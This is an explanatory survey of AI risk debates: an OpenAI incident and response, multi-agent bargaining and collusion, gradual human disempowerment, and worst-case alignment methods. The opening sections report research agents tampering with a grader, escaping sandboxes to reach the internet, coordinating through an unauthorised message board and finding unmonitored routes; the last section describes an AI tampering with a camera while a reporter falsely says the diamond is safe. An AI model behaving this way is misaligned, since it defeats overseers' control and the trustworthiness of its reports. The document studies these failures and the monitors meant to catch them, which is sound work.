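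These agents were poor at concealment. Some tampered with their outputs to fool the automated grader but wrote openly about it in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces before it acts. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This supports Kulveit's expectation that AI systems will deceive badly before they deceive well. It is much weaker evidence about Wentworth's hidden problems, since people can only investigate the failures they find. OpenAI searched its past training records with monitors it had improved using knowledge of this incident, so the monitors may be worse at finding anything unlike it. In a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

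### What OpenAI paused and resumed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and slowed its model development in response. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards. For its more capable models, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them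 to pause the activity.

Shlegeris had predicted this sort of industrial effort, and few outside researchers could have done the work. He had also predicted the gap that made it necessary. OpenAI already used AI to supervise AI, including a product feature in which one model reviews another's risky actions, but it hadn't applied these methods to the hacking evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In another test, the instructions and software from its consumer product made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the incident. These are all the company's own assessments, made with hindsight. If they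 are roughly right, OpenAI mainly lacked the diligence to use its existing safeguards everywhere.

The incident also exposes a weakness in iterative deployment, which relies on lessons from released products. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, which occurred during a test of what the model could do. Learning by trial and error requires such tests, and testing a sufficiently capable system could itself cause a catastrophe. Researchers should therefore secure and monitor internal testing at least as strictly as public products.

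In September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its improved environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the faults, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so routes that take more effort may remain.

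METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had looked for such routes in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its product safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

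Optimists can point out that OpenAI contained the September escape and reacted far faster than it had in May and June, while pessimists can reply that a model got out two months after the warning shot, despite an expensive overhaul. OpenAI repairs the faults it finds, but neither side can yet show whether it does so faster than its models learn to find new ones. Between the two incidents, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) to be its first model with critical hacking ability. The warning shot had delayed OpenAI's research by weeks and changed how it trained and tested its models, but the company kept building more capable ones. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon, and those developers will have to learn the same lessons from their own accidents or somebody else's.

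## What follows from expecting many competing AI systems?

People who expect many AI systems to compete for power usually conclude that aligning each one with its owner will not prevent disaster, because a faithful agent takes its owner's side when owners disagree. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) states that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge. Researchers who take this threat model seriously therefore study bargaining, promises, threats and rules that apply to many systems at once.

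### Two faithful agents and ten units

Suppose two companies must divide 10 units of electricity from a shared power station, and each sends an AI agent to negotiate. If the agents can't agree, neither company gets anything. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its company and tries to get it as much electricity as possible.

Before the talks, each agent can either stay flexible or commit irrevocably to demanding 6 units. Two flexible agents split the electricity equally. If only one has committed, the other does better to accept the remaining 4 units than to get nothing. If both have committed, their demands total 12 units when only 10 are available, so both companies get nothing.

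| | Agent B stays flexible | Agent B commits to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A stays flexible** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 6 |
| **Agent A commits to 6** | A gets 6, B gets 4 | Both get 0 |

Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will commit. A expects 6(1 − p) units from committing and 5(1 − p) + 4p, or 5 − p, from staying flexible, so committing is better whenever p is below 20%. If each agent thinks the other has a 10% chance of committing, both commit and their owners lose everything. Greater loyalty to their owners would not have prevented this, though better forecasting might have.

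This can happen even if neither agent is greedy. If one company paid for 60% of the power station and the other serves 60% of the customers, each agent could conclude that 6 units is its fair share. Hammond and colleagues note that there are often several reasonable ways to divide a resource, and that inconsistent demands can lead to conflict. A shared principle of division would solve the problem, but separate developers would have to choose the same one in advance.

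### Threats, promises and prepotent AI

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, works on conflicts of this kind. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning. The group worries especially about threats, because an agent that carries out a threat may deliberately do whatever its victim hates most.

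A commitment is credible when others believe the agent will keep it, for instance because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the agent much worse off. Credible commitments help with both promises and threats. A hacker who can guarantee to restore stolen data after payment will collect more ransoms.

Surrogate goals are one proposal for making threats less harmful. Suppose a blackmailer might threaten to delete a hospital's patient records. The hospital tells its AI agent in advance to treat losing a certain worthless file as just as bad as losing the records. The blackmailer can now threaten the file instead, and will prefer to if the file is slightly easier to delete, because the agent is just as likely to pay. If the agent refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the hospital loses only the worthless file and its patients are unharmed.

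This works only if the blackmailer believes the agent really has the new goal. The agent must also be exactly as willing to pay as before. If it pays more readily, it attracts more threats, and if it pays less readily, the blackmailer goes back to threatening the records. Developers can't yet instil goals in a neural network that precisely. The idea has some theoretical support, since Hammond and colleagues cite a proof that telling agents to pursue objectives other than their true ones sometimes leaves some parties better off and none worse off.

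*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers, proposed a broader field, cooperative AI, which studies how AI can help people and machines cooperate. One of the abilities it covers is commitment, which matters in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but an agent that defects alone earns 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so without a way to commit to cooperating, both end up with 1.

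Now suppose each agent has to act through a program that can first read the code of the other agent's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both agents submit it, both earn 3. An agent that switches to a different program makes its partner's program defect and earns at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. According to Hammond and colleagues, this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet. Companies keep their models secret, and nobody can read a neural network's intentions from its code.

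*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) dealt more directly with human survival and introduced the concept of prepotence. Critch defines prepotent AI roughly as AI that transforms the world and that people cannot turn off, or can turn off only with great difficulty, even by coordinating. Such an AI can be less capable than a human in many respects.

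Competition could make AI prepotent even if no single system resists shutdown. If hundreds of companies used AI to run ports, power grids and farms, a company that switched its system off would lose its customers to rivals, and a country that ordered all its companies to do so would fall behind other countries. Almost everyone would have to agree to shut down together. After some years, cities may depend on these systems for food, so that even an agreed shutdown would be ruinous.

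### Critch's ranking of research areas

After finishing ARCHES, Critch scored ten existing fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, calling the scores entirely subjective. He gave higher neglect scores to fields he thought got too little attention.

| Research area | What researchers try to do | Helpfulness for human survival | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
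| Accountability | Hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Interpretability | Make an AI system's reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | Design algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | Improve how people and machines work together | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Fairness | Make automated decisions fair | 6/10 | 3/10 |
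| Side-effect minimisation | Prevent unintended effects of pursuing a goal | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Agent foundations | Find mathematical principles of agency | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Train several agents together | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | Teach AI what people want | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keep AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 |

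The low score for preference learning was provocative because many alignment researchers consider it central to their problem. Critch expected companies to fund it anyway, since they need to know what their customers want. He also thought that progress in it would bring powerful systems to market sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties on their use. He said the same of alignment research in general, though he saw educational value in it.

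Critch considered how research would be used as well as how many systems it involved. Interpretability usually concerns a single model, but he thought it could help institutions that rely on AI understand each other well enough to cooperate. Multi-agent reinforcement learning involves many systems, but he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast machines. Machines that cooperate better with each other might also leave people out more easily.

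The fields near the top help governments make demands on AI companies. A legislature is unlikely to require something that companies can plausibly call impossible, and that claim is harder to make once researchers have published a method that works. Critch therefore encouraged computer scientists to anticipate the rules that society will want and show that companies can follow them. One reader objected that many such demands are unjust or ineffective, for example when established companies capture their regulator and use it to keep out competitors. Critch's strategy does depend on researchers choosing which demands deserve their help.

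He also considered scale. If people use AI a million times in ways that could cause a catastrophe, they must be about 99.99994% confident in each use, on average, to be even 55% confident that every use will be safe. This assumes the uses are independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances, which makes an entirely safe record more likely but also means that many copies could fail at once.

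Paul Christiano disputed the ranking in the comments. He argued that if a company releases a product once its reliability and speed together are good enough, then research that makes reliability easier to achieve will lead to more reliable products. Critch replied that the decision to release real technology depends mainly on reliability, so the research mostly brings the release date forward. Neither offered data, and the answer probably varies by industry.

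Christiano also suggested that aligned AI systems could represent people in existing markets, companies and democracies. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power doesn't make society healthier, and might bring about a destructive outcome sooner. He wanted developers to build AI that fits into society from the beginning, by being transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair to people other than its user.

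### How automated firms could push people out

The ranking contained no concrete story of extinction, so Critch (2021) supplied several in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. One of them, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with each other in materials, construction and machinery. Within a few years they need no human workers.

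Banks run by humans are too slow for these companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Consumers receive cheap goods, so courts that judge monopolies by their effect on consumers see no harm. In another version, the banks automate to keep up and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow richer until the stricter countries give way. When people realise that the companies are destroying what humans need to live, they already depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down.

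Critch varied who does what to show that it hardly affects the outcome. In each version, competition to produce more eventually removes people from the process, whether engineers lose their jobs before managers or banks adapt instead of being bypassed. He calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it continues even if different participants carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group will still arrive if someone else takes the lead or one person wanders off.

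He recommends two responses and thinks both may be necessary. First, developers can give every system a strong preference against pushing people aside. Second, governments and companies can reduce competitive pressure and introduce more cooperative ways of dealing with each other.

Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy thought that Critch had described ordinary misalignment. They asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would let them starve. Critch replied with a story about a board that regularly checks whether its automated chief executive is doing what it wants. The AI warns that its decisions will be less faithful to the board's wishes without the checks, but the board drops them because they slow the company down and rival boards are dropping theirs. Every board would prefer that they all kept the checks, but they fail to reach an agreement to do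 so.

Christiano considered it a central example of misalignment when an AI drifts away from what its owners want, whatever the reason. The disagreement is partly about what "misalignment" means and partly about what would help. If better alignment methods can make checking take almost no time or money, no board will have much reason to stop checking. But if even small delays would make a company lose its market, the boards need an agreement with each other, which better methods for aligning one system won't provide.

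Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how quickly ruthless competitors win. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, though simple compound growth gives a fall of only about a third. Critch thought the advantage of ignoring human values would be much larger early on, when small gains could let one country threaten another. A reviewer of Critch's story said that real economies are less efficient than Critch assumes, because large companies can stay wasteful for a long time and customers can rebel.

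### What the experiments have found

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to act together, and conflict happens when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when sellers keep prices high. Their report lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, problems of commitment and trust, abilities or goals that emerge only in a group, and weak security.

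The researchers ran their own test of miscoordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, which in the test had drivers move left. A third model described traffic scenes to both. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two systems can each follow their instructions and still block an emergency vehicle. But the researchers built the incompatibility into the training, and they expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

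The 2024 GovSim benchmark comes closer to conflict. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in three simulations where agents fished a lake, grazed a common pasture or managed pollution. Each agent gained by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they collectively took too much. Even the best models kept it going in only 54% of cases. Models have improved a lot since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems, but the incentive to take too much is the same.

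Hammond and colleagues describe another 2024 study, in which Rivera and colleagues gave AI agents control of eight simulated countries. All five language models tested escalated in some form, even when they started from neutral conditions and had peaceful options. The agents faced no real consequences and may have been imitating wars described in their training data.

The best evidence of harm from collusion comes from much simpler software, the pricing algorithms that German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in local markets with two competitors. An algorithm can learn that high prices are profitable even if nobody instructs it to collude. Researchers have since begun to audit language-model agents for collusion, as in *Colosseum* (2026). Collusion would also undermine safety methods in which one AI checks another. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents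 coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board.

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply, and regulators could require similar pauses for groups of AI agents. Hammond and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a unique identifier, so that others can check its reputation before dealing with it. Governments are starting to study such measures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures both in how agents interact and in how people govern them.

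### Can this work wait for better AI?

Perhaps aligned AI systems will negotiate so much better than humans that researchers can leave these problems to them. Kosoy argued that once people can align an AI with its user, they can ask it to design a more cooperative successor. The researcher Carl Shulman thought that aligned advisers would tell governments plainly if competition was about to kill everyone. He also noted that the United States, its allies and China make up much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries, so a few governments could impose a slowdown on everyone else. He believed that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, and that aligned systems could do the technical work on cooperation once they were clever enough.

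The reply is that AI systems may make binding commitments before they are capable enough to make them wisely. One participant in the discussion imagined leaders who put AI in charge of military decisions because it has performed well elsewhere. The AI sincerely but wrongly believes that automatic retaliation is the safest policy, and it persuades the leaders to adopt it. The other side does the same, a false alarm triggers both policies, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. A wiser AI built a year later would come too late to help. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such power to systems so poor at predicting disaster.

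History gives some support to both. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated, but no nuclear war followed. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane over Iraq, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

Commitments can also encourage haste. In the electricity example, the agent that visibly commits first gets 6 units as long as the other can still adapt. Daniel Kokotajlo called the rush to commit first a "commitment race". A threat or promise is more credible if no human can cancel it, so the race also gives owners a reason to give up control of their agents. Researchers can't leave this problem for later systems to solve if it arises from what people allow earlier ones to do. The most urgent work is therefore to decide which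 commitments AI agents may make, and to find ways for them to renegotiate safely, before governments and companies delegate important decisions to them.

A corrigible AI system accepts correction from its owner. This protects the owner from its own AI, but in some circumstances it could make war between owners more likely. *AI Neorealism* describes AI-enabled militaries whose corrigible systems cannot make credible commitments to each other, because an owner might reverse any promise. If new weapons also favour the attacker, each side may decide to strike first.

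## What follows from expecting a gradual loss of human influence?

People who expect a gradual loss of human influence usually conclude that aligning each AI system with its owner isn't enough, because institutions must also keep serving people they no longer need. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues set out this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. People might live comfortably for a long time while their wishes count for less and less. Kulveit and his colleagues think extinction could still follow, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources and people might lose the power to claim them.

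### Why institutions serve people

Societies serve people partly because they need human labour and thought. A company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them, and a government that ruins its citizens will run short of tax revenue and soldiers. Laws and elections also protect people, but they depend on human officials, judges and police officers who can refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments lose a practical reason to look after people, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

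David Duvenaud, another co-author of the paper, applied this argument to democracy in an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. He called liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily. Culture has faced a similar constraint, since beliefs that killed their followers or made them unproductive tended to die out with them. Once AI produces most of the wealth and culture, harmful beliefs could spread without that constraint.

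A remedy in one part of society can weaken people's influence in another. Suppose a country has an income of 1,000, of which workers earn 600. AI then replaces all the workers and doubles the country's income to 2,000, which goes entirely to the owners of AI companies. The government taxes these companies at 40% and divides the 800 among its citizens. The former workers may be better off, but they now depend on the state for their income. They can't strike, and the state would lose no revenue if they emigrated. The state relies on the AI companies for revenue, so it has more reason to please them than to please its citizens.

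Redistribution therefore protects people only as long as they can control the state. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, many of which have been undemocratic. These states are funded by resources such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens. Norway has both oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

### The four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening that of humans, and aligning whole systems.

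Researchers could measure human influence by tracking the share of national income that goes to wages, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, or how much popular media it produces. They could also check whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow without AI. It is hard to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces them. A doctor who uses AI to treat more patients may gain influence, while one who signs whatever the AI recommends has lost it, but statistics would count both as doctors using AI.

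Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring humans to make critical decisions, barring AI systems from owning property, or taxing the revenue they generate. "Gradual Disempowerment" treats such limits as stopgaps. A country that relies on slower human decisions gives up more of the benefits of AI as the technology improves, and its rivals may not impose the same limits.

To strengthen human influence, developers could build AI delegates that represent people in negotiations too fast or complicated for them to follow. Governments could make democratic procedures faster, and better forecasting tools could help voters predict a policy's effects. In the discussion of this research, one participant proposed prolonging the period in which a person working with AI achieves more than AI alone. A critic doubted this would work, because the easiest way to make AI more helpful to people is often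 to make it more capable in general, which would also end that period sooner.

Aligning whole systems is the most ambitious proposal and the least developed. Researchers would have to work out, for example, what could keep a government responsive to citizens who supply neither labour nor taxes. "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process it describes, so its proposals are better understood as a research programme than as a solution.

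### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh's accumulative path also involves gradual harm, but it ends in collapse. She imagines a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights violations. For example, if fake recordings have already destroyed trust in the news, a government will struggle to calm people after a cyberattack on the banks.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that, without any collapse, the economy and the state may run more efficiently than ever while serving people less. Backup power stations and secure banks would make the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes less likely, but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needs them. On Kasirzadeh's account, work on fraud, surveillance and other present harms matters more, since reducing them also reduces existential risk. Her account also supports having regulators watch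 how harms in different sectors aggravate each other, because an agency that looks only at banks or only at the news could miss the danger.

### Would solving alignment be enough?

Tom Davidson, who also studies how AI could help a small group seize power, criticised the disempowerment argument in 2025 notes that he called very rough. He thinks its most convincing versions either rely on misalignment or end with power concentrated among a few humans. He guesses that if people solved alignment, everyone being disempowered would be about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

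His economic objection is that people who lose their wages may still own capital. If AI systems own nothing, the income from their work goes to their human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could keep making copies until competition drove wages down to the cost of running each copy. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Most people might end up with very little, but shareholders would not.

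Davidson gives a similar answer about culture. AI may produce nearly everything people watch and read, but people with money still choose what to buy. Those who consume manipulative material will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who flourish. He admits this isn't guaranteed. He also expects, as Shulman does, that truthful AI advisers would warn political leaders before they lost power.

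David Krueger and his co-authors on the paper had answered similar objections in forum discussions. Krueger imagined two teams of people and AI competing for a week. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B asks for the same thing on the condition that its human members stay in charge. Krueger predicted that team A would survive, but its humans would no longer be in power.

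A critic replied that an aligned AI could pursue power for team B just as effectively and let the humans decide later how to use it. To estimate the effect of lacking a solution to alignment, the critic supposed that B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and that whoever finishes first wins everything. If B can already align its AI, it wins about half the time. Otherwise, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50% chance of success. It then wins only if it started more than a month ahead and the work succeeds, a chance of 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

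That is a large loss, but the critic blamed it on misalignment and expected B to suffer it only once. Krueger expects teams to suffer such losses repeatedly, because he thinks that establishing whether they can trust even a perfectly aligned AI will continue to take a lot of resources. As with the boards in Critch's story, those who skip the checks would keep getting ahead. Small losses compound over long periods, so a team that fell 2% further behind its rivals each year would lose about 87% of its relative size in a century.

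Kulveit doubts that aligning an AI with one person is even a clear goal, because people have conflicting desires. Someone may want both to save for old age and to enjoy the money now, and an AI can steer the choice by drawing attention to one desire or the other. If an AI keeps refining these conflicting values, he thinks the result could be almost anything, including something very bad. He concedes that existing AI systems sometimes do this surprisingly sensibly. Another participant suggested that if people lack wisdom, an AI that faithfully follows their preferences won't supply it.

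Duvenaud answers Davidson's argument about capital with the example of English aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution they owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Owning nearly everything at the start therefore doesn't guarantee influence later. But the aristocrats lost influence to industrialists, who were also human, so the example fits power concentration at least as well as it fits the disempowerment of everyone. Douglas told another sceptic that people could lose a great deal of influence even if AI systems had few rights, though he expected the limits on those rights to weaken first. If AI systems could own property, Davidson's argument would be much weaker.

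Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising. In his story, around 20 leading AI companies compete, and customers prefer AI that flatters them. People who rely heavily on it get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. The AI systems don't seek power, but they use more than 99% of the resources they manage for things of no value to humans. Warnings look like political attacks, and rival countries can't verify each other's AI well enough to make agreements. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. The story also assumes misaligned AI. He tried another version in which alignment is solved and companies could build truthful AI, but they don't offer it because truthful AI makes them look bad. He thought their employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

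The replies give better reasons to expect most people to lose influence than to expect everyone to. Solving alignment would probably let somebody stay in control, but ordinary citizens could still lose the ability to affect what companies and governments do. One forum participant gave about a 40% chance to an outcome like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration with the loss of democracy, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI. The 40% figure combines outcomes that Davidson separates, and the distinction may matter little in practice to someone without much capital. It does matter to researchers, because those worried about power concentration have to ask who owns and commands the AI as well as how much AI society uses.

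### Can people respond as the problems appear?

Davidson also thinks that much of this work can wait, because a gradual loss of influence, unlike a sudden takeover or a coup, gives people time to understand the problem, and they could use powerful AI to solve it. But Douglas thinks gradual disempowerment makes a takeover more likely, which is a reason to start earlier. A participant in one discussion wondered whether an aligned AI, if asked for help, might reply that people need to reform the government radically, but that it can't advise them on anything that might destabilise the state.

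The philosopher Petr Jedlička makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026): people will fight back. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would limit it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers that AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier protesters. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, for example because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does.

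Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives. A prediction of disempowerment might even turn out false because people resist in response to it. He doesn't claim that resistance will succeed, and he accepts that people might gradually lose influence for years before a sudden revolt.

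His historical examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had bargaining power because studios still needed scripts from them. A strike against a company with no human workers would achieve nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to be able to contain a revolt. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still depend on people. This counts against Davidson's suggestion to wait, unless somebody can recognise the loss of influence while strikes and elections still work.

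### Turning the argument into measurements

In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (May 2025), Douglas estimated that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. Researchers must first decide what they are measuring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence and the permanent loss of any realistic means to restore it. It represents influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but offers no data. Under this definition, a country with little human influence has not suffered permanent disempowerment if its citizens can still take back control. A survey of how much people use AI can't establish whether they could take back control.

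*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower problem that could be observed. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on the original disempowerment paper, and the other two were at Anthropic. The team used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. For instance, someone who wants to save a forest might ask an AI to write a comment for a public consultation and submit it without noticing that it supports clearing the trees.

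About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed. The team found signs that this had actually happened in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written. These figures are probably too low, since people who followed bad advice may never return to tell Claude. At 100 million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily.

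About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with such potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though this might reflect a change in who sent ratings. The classifier also adds uncertainty. It came within one severity level of human judges more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test when there are only four levels.

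Sharma and colleagues measured effects on individuals, while the disempowerment argument is about institutions. Someone who has Claude write their love letters can still vote and may still have a job. To connect the two, the researchers suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but express human values less faithfully, more of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. This is plausible, but the study of conversations doesn't test it.

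Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe potential for these harms more favourably than conversations in general, a result that does bear on Davidson's argument about culture. If companies train AI on such ratings, they may reward it for weakening people's judgement. Davidson could answer that his process takes years, as people see who flourishes and copy them, whereas users rate a conversation almost immediately. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends long-term studies of this kind for armed forces, where officers might otherwise notice their loss of control only after giving up their authority.

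## Should safety research assume the worst case or the typical case?

Researchers who share a threat model can still disagree about how pessimistic to be when they judge a safety method. Some reject any method that could plausibly fail, while others look for methods that work on the AI systems people actually build. It is better to assume the worst case when an AI may be working against its overseers or when a failure would be irreversible. Otherwise, researchers usually learn more from the typical case because they can test it.

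### Three separate questions

The "worst case" may refer to how adversarial the AI is, how unlucky its training was, or how much harm a single failure would do. Any of the three can be at its worst while the other two are harmless.

| Question | Typical case | Worst case | Example where only this is at its worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| How adversarial is the AI? | It makes mistakes but isn't working against anyone | It searches for flaws in every check on it | A laboratory deliberately trains a model to deceive and studies it where it can do no damage |
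| How unlucky is training? | Training produces roughly the model developers expected | Training produces the worst model it plausibly could | An email filter learns to judge messages by their length and misfiles some newsletters |
| How costly is a single failure? | People can correct it afterwards | Nobody can reverse it | A normally reliable AI with no hidden aims opens the wrong dam gate and floods a town |

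In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris distinguished assuming the worst about how an AI behaves from assuming the worst about which AI training happens to produce. Suppose a team closes 90 of the 100 loopholes in its checks. If the AI only makes random mistakes, this prevents about 90% of the trouble. If the AI is misaligned and searches for loopholes, it will use one of the remaining ten, so the team has gained very little. But the training process isn't designed to produce a misaligned AI. If 1% of the models that training could produce are misaligned, the developer has about a 1% chance of getting one. The developer therefore needs to know how common such models are, not just that they could exist.

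How much harm a single error can do determines whether a low error rate is good enough. An AI that makes a million decisions and gets one in 10,000 wrong will make about 100 errors. If each costs $50, its owner loses $5,000 and can retrain it, but the same error rate is unacceptable if any one error could destroy a city. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano argues that average performance is enough when no single decision matters much, because developers can keep collecting data and retraining. That holds only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training or seize resources. A hostile AI powerful enough to do either therefore makes the stakes high, though a weaker one may not.

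### How the worst-case method works

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano described how he tries to rule out "egregious" misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. He thinks of a training method and looks for a plausible story in which it produces such an AI. One such story, even an unlikely one, is enough for him to reject the method. He then looks for a method that would prevent the failure in that story, and repeats the process. He also rejects methods that would leave the AI uncompetitive with one trained without such precautions.

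The failure stories can be strange but can't contradict known facts. In one, an AI predicted the world by simulating it in so much detail that the simulation had to include the AI's own computer. Christiano dismissed this as impossible, but he didn't dismiss a similar story with a less detailed simulation. If every method fails, he tries to explain why, since a clear example where misalignment seems unavoidable would also be a useful result. He guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure.

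In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied this approach at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions would make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the AI must contain information about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the AI to report such information honestly.

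The obvious method is to add a part of the AI that answers questions, called a "reporter", and train it on simple situations where people know what happened. The researchers thought it plausible that the reporter would then answer honestly in complicated situations too, but it could also learn to give whatever answer a person watching the video would give. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in the simple situations, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the AI later finds a plan that would fool a person, the second kind will report that the diamond is safe.

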